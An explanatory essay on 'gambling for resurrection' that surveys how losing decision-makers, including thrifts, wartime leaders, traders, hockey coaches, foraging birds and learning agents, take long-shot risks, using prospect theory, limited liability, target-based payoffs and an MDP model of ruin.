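# Gambling for resurrection: do agents that judge outcomes against a reference point take desperate risks when they are losing?

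## What it means to gamble for resurrection

To gamble for resurrection is to take a long shot, usually a bad bet on average, because it is the only way back from a losing position. Economists use the phrase for failing banks and political scientists use it for leaders who are losing wars, but it applies to anyone who risks a larger loss rather than accept the present one.

A trader has lost $10 million of her employer's money since January. She can close her positions today and make the loss final, or she can make one more trade, with a one-in-five chance of winning back the whole $10 million and a four-in-five chance of leaving her $15 million down. The trade will probably make her losses worse, but it is the only move that can bring her back to zero. If she makes it for that reason, she is gambling for resurrection. The definition doesn't specify why getting back to zero matters so much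 to her.

### Where the term comes from

American writers on banking were already using the phrase by 1990. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, put it in quotation marks, as an expression others used, when describing the collapse of the savings and loan associations, or thrifts. Thrifts took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. A surge in interest rates between 1979 and 1981 had wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices. In 1981, 85% of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts lost money. Regulators merged or liquidated only some of the worst cases and let many insolvent thrifts stay open.

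The owners of an insolvent thrift had little or nothing left to lose. If a risky investment failed, the deposit insurer, backed by the taxpayer, would eventually cover the extra loss. If it paid off, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners would keep the profit. So a bet could be good for the owners even if it was bad on average for the owners and insurer taken together. Romer and Weingast mainly asked why thrifts were allowed to gamble, and their answer was that Congress held the regulators back. A gamble for resurrection requires someone who wants to make it and is still in charge after the losses.

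*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) presents a formal model of gambling for resurrection in war. In the model, a head of state knows far more about a foreign intervention than the public does. The public cannot tell whether a war was a sensible decision at the time, so it judges the leader by how the war turns out. The threat of dismissal discourages reckless wars, but perversely it also leads a leader whose war is going badly to keep fighting, even when a well-informed public would stop, because stopping would mean losing office.

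In these accounts, the thrift owner and the head of state gamble because they calculate that it is their best option, not because they have any special feeling about losses. The idea that losing itself changes a person's taste for risk comes from psychology, and explaining it requires a little decision theory.

### Expected value, expected utility and prospect theory

The expected value of a gamble is its average outcome, found by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding them up. The trader's last trade has an 80% chance of a $15 million loss and a 20% chance of no loss, so its expected value is a loss of $12 million. Closing the position would mean a loss of $10 million, so the gamble is $2 million worse on average.

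People do not always choose the option with the highest average payoff, and economists do not think they should. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, ranks options by average utility instead of average money, where utility measures how much each final outcome matters to the person choosing. Utility usually rises more slowly as wealth grows, because a second million improves a life less than the first. Someone with $100,000 in savings can therefore reasonably refuse to toss a coin for double or nothing, even though the expected value of the toss is the $100,000 she already has. Economists call this risk aversion.

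In the theory's usual form, choices depend only on final outcomes. Suppose one trader's account has fallen from $100 million to $90 million, while a colleague's has stood at $90 million all along. If both are offered the same bet, with the same consequences for their careers, they face the same possible final outcomes, so they should make the same choice if they have the same tastes. A reference-dependent agent breaks this rule because its choices also depend on gains and losses relative to some reference point.

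Prospect theory is the best-known account of how people judge outcomes against a reference point. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 to describe how people choose, without claiming that they choose well. The theory centres on a value function, a curve that turns a gain or a loss into felt value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) described the curve as "concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains". The theory has four parts.

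The reference point is the level against which a person judges outcomes as gains or losses. It need not be zero or the status quo. An employee who expected a $5,000 bonus and receives $3,000 is richer than before, but she may still see the result as a $2,000 loss.

Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Many people, for example, turn down a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100. But loss aversion alone does very little to explain the trader's gamble. If her reference point is the level of her account in January, each of her possible outcomes is either a loss or zero. Making every loss twice as painful doubles the pain of both closing her position and betting, so it doesn't change which she prefers.

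Diminishing sensitivity does push her towards the bet. The further an outcome lies from the reference point, the less each extra dollar counts, so the step from losing $10 to losing $20 feels bigger than the step from losing $1,010 to losing $1,020. Among gains, this makes people cautious, since the second half of a prize adds less than the first. Among losses, it makes them more willing to take risks, an effect called loss-domain convexity. For the trader, losing a further $5 million hurts less than half as much as losing the first $10 million did. If it hurts less than a quarter as much, she already prefers the bet at its true odds.

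The last element is probability weighting, the tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A lottery ticket with one chance in a million sells for more than a millionth of the prize. The trader may likewise treat the one-in-five chance of escape as larger than it is, and the four-in-five chance of a deeper loss as smaller.

The best-known evidence for the curve's change of direction is what Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect, in which people's preferences reverse when gains become losses. In their 1979 paper, they asked people to choose between a certain 3,000 (in Israeli pounds) and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four in five took the certain sum, though the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, more than nine in ten took the gamble, though it was now the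 worse option on average. Like the trader, they were choosing between a sure loss and an 80% chance of a larger one. But the stakes were hypothetical, and nobody in the experiment had just lost anything, whereas the trader had spent nine months accumulating losses.

### Learning agents and language-model agents

Similar questions arise for software that makes decisions. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward. The reward is simply a number that the designers have attached to what happens, and the word implies no feeling. For an automated trading program it might be the change in the account each minute. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it observes. An episode is one run from start to finish, say a trading day, and the return is the total reward over the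 episode. At noon the program has an accumulated return, the part collected so far, and the rest of the day still to come. Training adjusts the policy so that actions which tend to lead to higher returns become more frequent. (The phrase "value function" exists in this field too, with an unrelated meaning: the reward an agent can expect from a given point onward, or expected future reward.)

Agents are usually trained to maximize expected return. An agent that did this perfectly would ignore the morning's losses, except where they changed what it could still do. If it were $10 million down at noon and had the trader's two options, it would close. Suppose instead that the designers give the program a reward of 1 if the day ends without a loss and 0 otherwise. Closing at $10 million down now gives a reward of 0 for certain, while the long shot has a one-in-five chance of a reward of 1, so the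 best policy is to take the long shot. The program gambles because its designers put a threshold in its reward, even though nothing in the program resembles the value function of prospect theory.

A language-model agent is harder to classify. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, and most models in use are trained further, often with reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it work in a loop. The model writes a command, such as an order to buy shares, the tool carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. That input can therefore include a record of the agent's losses so far. If the agent raises its stakes after a loss, the source might be the human behaviour in the text it learned from, the rewards of its later training,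 or an instruction to finish the quarter in profit.

### The question

If two agents are in the same position, with the same options, odds and future consequences, but one has fallen there from above its reference point, does that agent take the long shot more often? If it does, would it also accept a risk of catastrophe?

Loss-domain convexity is only one possible cause of taking more risk when behind. Another is limited liability, under which the decision-maker keeps the gains but does not bear losses beyond some point. A deadline could also produce this behaviour, as could a threshold such as the one in the trading program's reward. The trader may also misjudge the odds and believe that her luck is due to turn. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since reckless traders are more likely than careful ones to end up $10 million down.

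*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models wartime leaders who care only about staying in office, and whose chance of staying depends on how the war ends. When the war is going badly, a somewhat better result improves a leader's chance more than an equally large worsening harms it, so the leader seeks risk. When the war is going well, the leader avoids risk. Plotted against the outcome of the war, the leader's utility is S-shaped, bending upward over bad outcomes and downward over good ones, much like the curve in prospect theory. But the model assumes no psychology of loss, and the shape comes entirely from the rules for keeping office. An observer who saw only the leader's choices would struggle to tell which explanation was right. Changing the rules would stop the risk-seeking if the rules caused it, but might do nothing if the cause was the psychology of loss.

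A long shot and a small chance of catastrophe are different gambles. Suppose the trader has a third option, which is to sell other investors insurance against a market crash. In 99 cases out of 100 the premiums bring her back to zero, and in the remaining case she loses $2 billion and the bank fails. The average result is a loss of $20 million, far worse than that of the long shot. But selling insurance nearly always works and can look like skill for years, while the long shot usually fails, and soon. In prospect theory, probability weighting makes the long shot more attractive to her because she overweights the one-in-five chance of escape. It also makes selling insurance less attractive because she overweights the one-in-a-hundred chance of ruin. Willingness to take one of these gambles is therefore only weak evidence of willingness to take the other.

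Some real gambles combine the two. Goemans and Fey recount that by the end of 1916, Germany's political leaders badly needed a peace good enough to keep them in power. They turned to unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war against them. The gamble was a long shot, and its likely result was disastrous.

Theory can show which assumptions lead to a gamble, but several different assumptions do, so theory alone cannot establish which one applies to a given trader or general. Experiments address the question most directly because they can hold the odds and consequences fixed and vary only whether a participant is behind, but they usually involve small sums and put nobody's career at risk.

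The records of traders, banks, wars and firms have the stakes that experiments lack, but a loss in these settings changes many things at once. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) describes the competing pressures on a bank in trouble. Its shareholders have little left to lose, which favours a gamble. Several other pressures favour caution: its managers have reputations to protect, its depositors may run, its bondholders may have written limits into their contracts, and the bank keeps a valuable franchise if it survives. Records also leave out some gambles. A bank that gambles and fails within the year drops out of the next year's figures, and a trader whose secret gamble succeeds may never be noticed.

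Mathematics can sometimes establish which policy is best for a learning algorithm under a stated reward, which no one can do for a military general. The program may still learn a different policy. A researcher can also put the same choice to the same language model a thousand times and change only the sentence about past losses, which is impossible with people. But the model's training text probably included descriptions of prospect theory and many stories about gamblers, and its answer to a question about a casino may be a poor guide to what it does with a live account.

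## What prospect theory predicts for someone who is behind

The 1979 version of prospect theory specified the shapes of its curves but few numbers. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the numbers by fitting equations to the choices of 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. These equations predict which gambles a person who is behind will accept, and the predictions are very different for a long shot and for a small chance of catastrophe.

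### The equations

Each student spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts, which let the experimenters find the sure gain or loss that the student valued the same as each gamble. The sums were hypothetical, and every student received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman defended using hypothetical sums by citing experiments in which real money had made little difference. In one, students in Beijing earned about three times their normal monthly income in a session, and they still valued a 5% chance of a prize at roughly three times its expected value. But they were playing for gains, so the result is weak evidence about losses of that size.

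The value function has one branch for gains and one for losses:

v(x) = x^α for a gain of x

v(−x) = −λ × x^β for a loss of x

The median student had α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. The exponents α and β set the curvature, and the multiplier λ sets the degree of loss aversion. If β were 1, losing $200 would hurt twice as much as losing $100, but at 0.88 it hurts 1.84 times as much.

A second equation turns the stated probability p into a decision weight, the number by which the theory multiplies an outcome's value:

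w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

If c were 1, weights would equal probabilities. The median c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With c at 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.040, a 50% chance gets 0.454 and a 90% chance gets 0.775. The value of a gamble between a loss and zero is the value of the loss times its weight. If both outcomes are losses, the worse one gets a weight of w(p), where p is its probability, and the milder one gets 1 − w(p).

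Curvature and weighting together produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. The median student's answers show it:

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | Worth a sure $14 (average $5): seeks risk | Worth a sure $78 (average $95): avoids risk |
| Losing $100 | As bad as a sure loss of $8 (average $5): avoids risk | As bad as a sure loss of $84 (average $95): seeks risk |

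The left-hand column covers lottery tickets and insurance. Someone who is behind usually faces the choices in the bottom row, where the theory predicts risk-taking if the worse outcome is likely and caution if it is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

### A long shot

Take an agent with the median parameters that is 100 down, measured from a reference point that stays at zero. It can stop there, or it can take a gamble with a 10% chance of returning to zero and a 90% chance of ending L down. Stopping has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, and the gamble has a value of −2.25 × 0.775 × L^0.88. The 2.25 for loss aversion cancels, so the agent gambles if

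0.775 × (L/100)^0.88 < 1

which holds until L reaches about 134. At that limit the average loss is about 120, against a certain loss of 100.

An agent that cared only about averages would refuse the gamble once L passed 111. Curvature of the value function alone raises that limit to about 113, while probability weighting alone raises it to 129. So nearly all of this agent's willingness to take bad long shots comes from treating a 90% chance of a deeper loss as if it were 77.5%. Curvature, the usual explanation, adds very little. The students' own answers are close to the equations' prediction here. The median student considered a 90% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $155, which scales to a limit of 129.

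The trader with the one-in-five chance of escape risked an extra $5 million. By these equations, losing it would hurt her 43% as much as losing the first $10 million did. If she weighted the outcomes by their true probabilities, she would refuse the bet. But she gives an 80% chance of a loss a weight of only 0.669, so she accepts it. She would still accept it if failure left her $15.7 million down.

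### A rare catastrophe

If the same agent starts at its reference point and faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000, it will pay up to about 25 to remove the risk, even though the expected loss is only 10. It will pay this much because it gives the 1% chance four times its true weight.

Being behind makes the agent even more willing to insure against an unlikely large loss. If it is already down 100 and faces a 1% chance of losing another 1,000, it will pay up to 33 to remove the risk. The premium now falls on a flatter part of the value curve, so paying it hurts less than it would if the agent were not behind.

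A gamble that would probably erase the loss is a harder test. Suppose the agent is 100 down and can take a gamble with a 99% chance of returning it to zero and a 1% chance of leaving it 10,000 down. The average loss is 100, the same as stopping. If the agent weighted the outcomes by their true probabilities, convexity would make it accept any possible loss up to about 18,700. But prospect theory gives the 1% chance a weight of 0.040, which makes the gamble 2.3 times as bad as stopping. The agent therefore refuses, and would accept only if the possible loss were smaller than about 3,900. It would reject the trader's option of selling crash insurance by a wider margin, since a 1% chance of losing $2 billion is 4.2 times as bad as accepting the $10 million loss.

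So the median agent accepts a long shot that will probably deepen its losses, but refuses a gamble with a small chance of catastrophe. The curvature of the value function favours taking both gambles. Probability weighting also favours the long shot, but it discourages the second gamble, and there its effect is stronger than that of curvature.

The evidence for that second result is thin. The weighting equation fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may treat very small ones as "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". They tested only two gambles with a 1% chance of loss. The median student equated a 1% chance of losing $200 with a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 with a sure loss of $14. The equations give about $5 and $10. An agent that neglected the 1% chance would treat a 99% chance of recovery as a certainty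 and accept the gamble however large the possible catastrophe was.

### Doubling up

Whether an agent accepts a coin toss for 100 depends on its position. At the reference point, it refuses. (The median student wanted a possible win of $202 before risking a loss of $100.) If the agent is 100 ahead, the toss is double or nothing on its gain, and the agent refuses again. If the agent is 100 down, heads takes it back to zero and tails leaves it 200 down. The gamble is then 0.454 × 1.84 = 0.84 times as bad as stopping, so the agent accepts.

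If the agent loses, it is 200 down and can toss again for 200. Under a power function, only the ratio between the sure loss and the possible larger loss matters. That ratio is the same at each step, so the agent accepts at 200 down, at 400, at 800 and at every later step. It would even accept a coin somewhat biased against it, because by Tversky and Kahneman's equations a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200.

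Now suppose the agent has to commit in advance to a run of tosses, doubling the stake after each loss and stopping at the first win. Every such plan has an average loss of 100, the same as stopping at once.

| Tosses in the plan | Chance of losing them all | Final loss | Decision weight | Badness compared with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 200 | 0.454 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 400 | 0.294 | 0.99 |
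| 3 | 1 in 8 | 800 | 0.194 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 1,600 | 0.128 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.008 | 3.69 |

The agent accepts a plan of one toss, barely accepts a plan of two, and refuses a plan of three or more. But if it decides one toss at a time, it will make all ten tosses as long as it keeps losing and can still borrow.

The contradiction arises because decision weights don't multiply as probabilities do. Three losses in a row have a probability of one in eight, which gets a weight of 0.194 when taken as a single risk. But each loss alone, with a probability of one half, gets a weight of 0.454, and three of those weights multiply to only 0.094. An agent that looks only at the next toss never weighs the three losses together, so it gives ruin about half the weight it would in a three-toss plan. If the agent used the true probabilities, there would be no contradiction, because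 convexity alone favours every plan in the table.

This makes the previous calculation less reassuring. The agent's aversion to rare catastrophes protects it when the catastrophe comes as one choice with a stated probability. It doesn't protect the agent from reaching a catastrophe through a series of coin tosses, and several rogue traders reached theirs by doubling their bets after losses. Foresight would help in some cases. If the agent can afford exactly three tosses and realizes that it will take the second and third if it loses the first, it refuses to start. It would also stop if it came to treat its current position as its new reference point, because it refuses fair coin tosses when it is neither ahead nor behind.

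### Ruin, and differences between people

The equations treat a debt of 51,200 just like a debt of 100, though few people would. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky made an exception for intolerable losses, such as one that would force someone to sell his house and move to a worse neighbourhood. Near such a point, aversion to loss may rise steeply, and the loss curve can bend the other way, making people more cautious.

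Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, looked for risk-seeking over losses among business managers in the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands. A typical series began with a choice between a sure loss of $10 and a coin toss between losing $20 and losing nothing. If the manager took the toss, the next gamble had a higher chance of losing $20 and a prize that kept the average loss at $10. The point at which the manager became indifferent between the gamble and the sure loss gave an exponent for losses, with values below 1 meaning risk-seeking. Of the 224 managers who gave usable answers, 158 (71%) had an average exponent below 1.

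For 75 of the managers, the gambles involved millions of dollars of company money. Laughhunn and colleagues told them that losing $20 million on any one gamble would cause severe liquidity problems and possibly bankruptcy. Of the 75, 41 sought risk when the possible losses were well below $20 million, and 27 did when a gamble could lose the full amount. The paper's abstract reports that 64% "switched" to risk aversion, but that is the share who were risk averse when ruin was possible, and many of them had already been risk averse when it wasn't. By the figures in the text, 21 managers switched to risk aversion and 7 switched the other way.

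The threat of ruin made 21 of the 41 risk-seekers cautious, but the other 20 kept seeking risk. Overweighting of small chances cannot explain why the 21 switched, because the first gamble in the series carried an even chance of ruin. They were probably restrained by the size of the loss or its effect on the firm. All the choices were hypothetical, though, and a manager whose company might really fail could behave differently.

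The exponents also varied widely between managers. Half were below 0.5, which implies far more curvature than Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88, while 66 managers had exponents above 1. The method did not separately account for probability weighting, so some of the very low exponents may reflect how managers weighted probabilities more than how their value functions curved. Still, variation on roughly this scale greatly affects the prediction about catastrophe. With the median weights and a loss exponent of 0.70 or less, the agent accepts the 1% chance of ending 10,000 down. At 0.5, it accepts a 1% chance of ending more than 60,000 down.

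The prediction about long shots is much more robust. Even an agent with an exponent of 2, whose value curve strongly favours caution among losses, takes the 10% chance of escape as long as failure would leave it no more than about 114 down, slightly past the fair limit of 111. Probability weighting alone is enough to make it accept a gamble beyond the fair limit.

Tversky and Kahneman's students also differed. The three who departed from the fourfold pattern all took the risk in most of their choices about unlikely losses, one of them 60% of the time and the other two 80%. A student's answers about likely losses barely predicted her answers about unlikely ones, with an average correlation of 0.06. Part of that is noise, since even two gambles of the same type gave correlations of only about 0.4. But it supports treating the appetite for risk when losses are likely separately from the appetite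 when they are unlikely.

### When people learn the odds from experience

The calculations so far assume that someone has told the agent the odds, but a trader or a general seldom has them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared the two situations with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read descriptions of the gambles. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each press showed one outcome drawn from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point.

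In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who learned them by pressing buttons. Another problem offered a sure loss of 3 or an 80% chance of losing 4, so the unlikely event was escaping without a loss. This time 72% of those who read the odds gambled, compared with 44% of those who learned from experience. People who learned from experience behaved as if they gave rare events too little weight, which reversed both of prospect theory's predictions for someone facing a loss. They were much less willing to take a long shot at avoiding the loss, and much more willing to accept a small chance of a large one.

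Small samples explain much of the result. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, or roughly seven times per button. An event with a 10% chance on each draw has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. In the first problem, 12 of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than its true odds implied, and all 12 gambled. Six of the other 13 did too. Recent draws also had more influence on choices, and a rare event is unlikely to be among them. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

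Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that the apparent underweighting of rare events might be only sampling error. Someone who has never seen a large loss isn't underweighting it, because as far as she knows it doesn't exist. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The largest review of the question, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), drew on more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found that sampling error was the largest cause of the gap between choices made from description and choices made from experience, but that some of the gap remained when experiments nearly eliminated sampling error.

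The gap in that review averaged 9.7 percentage points. It almost disappeared when both options were risky and rose to about 20 points when one was safe. The larger figure is the relevant one here, because an agent that can stop and accept its loss has a safe option. When one option was safe, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer. Wulff and colleagues found that people missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of the trials where they chose how long to sample.

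None of these students was recovering from a loss, and the worst result in the Haifa experiment cost 64 cents. But the arithmetic of small samples applies at any stake, and it matters most for doubling up. An agent with enough credit for three doublings gets all its money back in seven runs out of eight. After five runs, it has a slightly better than even chance of never having seen one fail.

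## Why a gamble can pay without any special attitude to losses

Prospect theory attributes long shots to how people value losses and weight probabilities. But an agent that has no special attitude to losses, knows the odds and cares only about its average payoff will sometimes take the same long shots.

### When someone else pays for failure

Suppose a bank has assets worth 95 and owes 100 to insured depositors. If it closes today, the owners get nothing and the insurer makes up the missing 5. The owners can instead put everything into an investment with a 10% chance of turning the assets into 150 and a 90% chance of turning them into 50. This lowers the expected value of the assets from 95 to 60. But the owners keep 50 if the investment works and lose nothing more if it fails, so the expected value of their stake rises from 0 to 5, while the insurer's expected loss rises from 5 to 45.

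The same owners would refuse this investment if the bank's assets were worth more than 105, because closing would then leave them with more than 5. Limited liability alone therefore leads weak banks to gamble and strong ones to decline, which is much the same pattern that prospect theory predicts. If the owners of the weak bank had to cover even an eighth of any shortfall, the gamble would no longer pay.

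Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, used this reasoning to explain why firms don't borrow nearly all their money. Nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would favour investments with enormous payoffs and little chance of success. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money and only a small stake of one's own. An ordinary lender can protect itself by refusing the loan or charging more for it, but insured depositors have little reason to do either.

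A gamble of this kind need not have a low chance of success. Dewatripont and Tirole (2012), in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Banking Regulation*, extended their 1994 theory with a model in which whoever controls a bank can liquidate it, continue normally or "gamble for resurrection". Continuing can end in a large profit, a middling one or nothing. Gambling makes the large profit slightly more likely but rules out the middling one.

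In a simple example, a bank that continues has a 40% chance of returning 1, a 40% chance of returning 0.5 and a 20% chance of returning nothing, while a bank that gambles has an even chance of returning 1 or nothing. Continuing returns more on average, 0.6 compared with 0.5. If the bank owes 0.2, its shareholders expect 0.44 from continuing and 0.40 from gambling, so they continue. If it owes 0.4, creditors take most of the 0.5 return. The shareholders then expect 0.28 from continuing and 0.30 from gambling, so they gamble. The creditors never prefer gambling, since they gain nothing from returns above what the bank owes them. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore favour moving control to creditors after bad results. They warn that forbearance, in which regulators quietly relax capital requirements during a recession, leaves control with shareholders who have a reason to gamble.

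Owners also have something to lose if the bank's future business, its franchise, is valuable. Take the first bank again, but with assets of 103. Closing gives the owners 3 and gambling gives them an average of 5. If a bank that stays solvent also keeps a franchise worth more than about 2.2, the owners do better by leaving the assets alone. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, showed that capital requirements, the usual remedy, discourage gambling by putting the owners' money at risk but also encourage it by reducing the value of the franchise. Even banks with an incentive to gamble may not do so. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed American banks tended to reduce their risk.

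People who aren't owners can have limited liability too. If a trader will lose her job over a $10 million loss, a $15 million loss may leave her no worse off. Game Theory 101's *Gambling for Resurrection* describes a leader who faces the same punishment however badly he loses a war.

### When only reaching the target counts

A gambler has $50 and needs $100 tonight. Any smaller sum is useless to her. She can bet on red at American roulette, a bet that pays even money and wins 18 times in 38. If she bets the whole $50 on one spin, she has a 47% chance of reaching $100. If she bets $1 at a time until she reaches $100 or loses everything, her chance is about 0.5%.

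The casino keeps an average of 5.3% of every dollar she stakes, so the single large bet costs her $2.63 on average. If she bet a dollar at a time, she would need about 940 bets on average to either reach her target or run out of money, and they would cost her $49.49. Small bets expose her money to the casino's advantage repeatedly, even though they look cautious. Even bets of $10 would give her only a 37% chance of reaching her target.

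The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy beats "bold play" in this game, and Siegrist sets out the proof in *How to Gamble If You Must*. A bold gambler stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. She stakes $25 when she has $25 and also when she has $75, so the share of her money at risk falls as she approaches the target. Some other strategies are also optimal. With $60 she could stake $40 and try to finish at once, or she could stake $10 and fall back on larger bets if she loses. Both plans, followed correctly, give the same chance of success, so the size of one bet is weak evidence of how desperate she is. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) showed in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that bold play can stop being optimal when the casino caps stakes, for example at certain amounts between a quarter and a third of the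 target.

If the odds favoured her, she would do better with small bets. With 20 wins in 38 instead of 18, one bet of $50 would succeed 53% of the time, while bets of $1 would succeed 99.5% of the time. The target makes a large gamble attractive here only because the odds are against her. An agent that has fallen behind but has favourable odds should usually be patient and take small risks.

But a gambler with time for only one more bet has to stake the whole $50, even at favourable odds.

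### Deadlines and rivals

Ice hockey is an unusually clean example of a deadline. A team losing near the end of a game may replace its goaltender with an extra attacker, which leaves its own goal empty. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) estimates the effect from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. With both goaltenders in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one team removes its goaltender, its own chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%, so the move clearly worsens the team's expected goal difference.

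But a team gets no points for losing narrowly. At these scoring rates, a team that is one goal down with a minute left has a 3.8% chance of scoring the next goal if it keeps its goaltender on the ice and a 10.1% chance if it pulls the goaltender. Pulling the goaltender also raises the opponent's chance of scoring next from 3.8% to 22.1%, but a goal by the opponent would only make a likely defeat heavier.

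Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the game, calculating for each score and each ten-second interval whether keeping or removing the goaltender earned more league points on average. A team one goal down should remove its goaltender with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two goals down with 13 minutes left. Coaches usually waited until the last minute or so. The corrected rates do not explain the delay, because the extra attacker would have to be 60% less effective before waiting until the last minute became roughly optimal. A team that followed the model would earn about four more points over an 82-game season than one that never removed its goaltender, enough to change who reached the playoffs.

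So these professionals took too few risks when they were behind. In *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, Zia Zaman and Hong Ming Tan suggest that this may be because a coach needs to justify an unpopular decision to the fans. Their model adds the position of the puck and assumes that the goaltender cannot return for a minute. Under this model, a team one goal down should pull its goaltender with 9 minutes 10 seconds left if play restarts near the opponent's goal, but with only 10 seconds left if it restarts near its own.

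In a tournament, the result an agent has to beat depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two fund managers are competing for one promotion, and one trails by four percentage points with a month to go. If she copies her rival's investments, she stays four points behind. A different investment with a 30% chance of gaining five points and a 70% chance of losing five would lower her average return, but it would give her a 30% chance of promotion if her rival's return is flat. The rival can remove that chance by buying the same investment, so a gamble helps her only if her rival doesn't also take it.

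Biologists have applied the same logic to hungry animals. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night. One feeding place reliably provides 9 units, while another provides 4 or 12 with equal probability, an average of 8. The bird will die if it chooses the reliable place, but has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the variable one. If it needed only 8 units, it should choose the reliable place. This energy-budget rule predicts that an animal will seek variable food sources when its expected intake falls short of its needs and avoid them otherwise.

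Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported in 1980 that yellow-eyed juncos, small songbirds, switched preferences much as the energy-budget rule predicts. Later experiments gave mixed results, and many found little effect of hunger. In a 1996 review, Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson found a more regular pattern, which depended on what was uncertain. Animals tended to avoid variable amounts of food but to prefer variable waiting times. The energy-budget rule is correct as arithmetic but much less reliable as a description of how animals choose.

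### When ruin is coming anyway

The bird gambles to escape death. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) showed that an agent may gamble near ruin even when it has no prospect of escaping. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of step-by-step choice, and Bellman optimality means choosing at every step the action with the highest expected future reward.

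In Chen's model, the agent's position is a single number, its distance from ruin. At each step it chooses between a safe action, which moves it by a fixed amount, and a risky one, which moves it up or down with known odds. Its reward is the change in its position, so a loss of 10 counts as much as a gain of 10. If its position falls to zero or below, it receives a fixed penalty and the process ends. In the two main examples, rewards and penalties count for 5% less with each step of delay.

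In the decline example, the safe action loses 16. The risky action has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of losing 50, so it loses 18 on average. The agent takes the safe action when far from ruin but gambles whenever it is within 16 units of ruin.

At 10 units from ruin, for instance, the safe action brings ruin immediately. The gamble has a 40% chance of lifting the agent to 40 units, from which it can take two safe steps and then gamble again. Ruin is eventually certain whatever the agent does, but the penalty of 100,000 counts for less the later it comes. The expected future reward is about −87,000 if the agent gambles and −95,000 if it doesn't.

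The agent behaves in the opposite way when its situation is improving. In the growth example, the safe action gains 1, while the risky action gains 24 with a probability of 65% and loses 30 otherwise. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, but a single loss would end the process if the agent were less than 30 units from ruin. The agent therefore takes the safe action until it has built up that distance.

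Chen solved the model for 495 combinations of settings. In all 69 that involved decline, the agent gambled in the positions closest to ruin. A simple learning program that did not know the odds in advance closely reproduced both main examples. Adding random noise to the outcomes changed the figures somewhat but did not change the pattern.

The size of the penalty matters more than the uniform result suggests. Losing 16 at every step forever amounts to a loss of 320 after discounting, so if the penalty for ruin is much smaller than that, the agent does better to be ruined than to keep losing. By Chen's equation, the agent in the decline example gambles at the brink only if the penalty exceeds roughly 360. With a penalty of 100, as in the growth example, it would take the safe action and be ruined.

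The resemblance to prospect theory is also looser than the title implies. In prospect theory, people gamble when losing because their value curve bends upward among losses. In Chen's model, the curve of expected future reward bends upward near ruin only in the growth example, where the agent plays safe. In the decline example, the curve rises in steps and flattens farther from ruin, yet the agent gambles. Chen does not claim to explain human behaviour, and the model leaves out reference points and probability weighting. It also has only two actions, known odds and one kind of ruin.

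For a trader or a bank, the most important omission is the actions the agent cannot take. If the agent in decline could stay where it was without any loss, it would do so and never gamble. Many decision-makers who are behind can stop, even if stopping is unpleasant. Chen's result applies to those who cannot, such as a firm that loses money every month and has no way to cut its costs. When such an agent accepts a 60% chance of immediate ruin, the safe alternative may be worse.

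### Mistaken odds and past decisions

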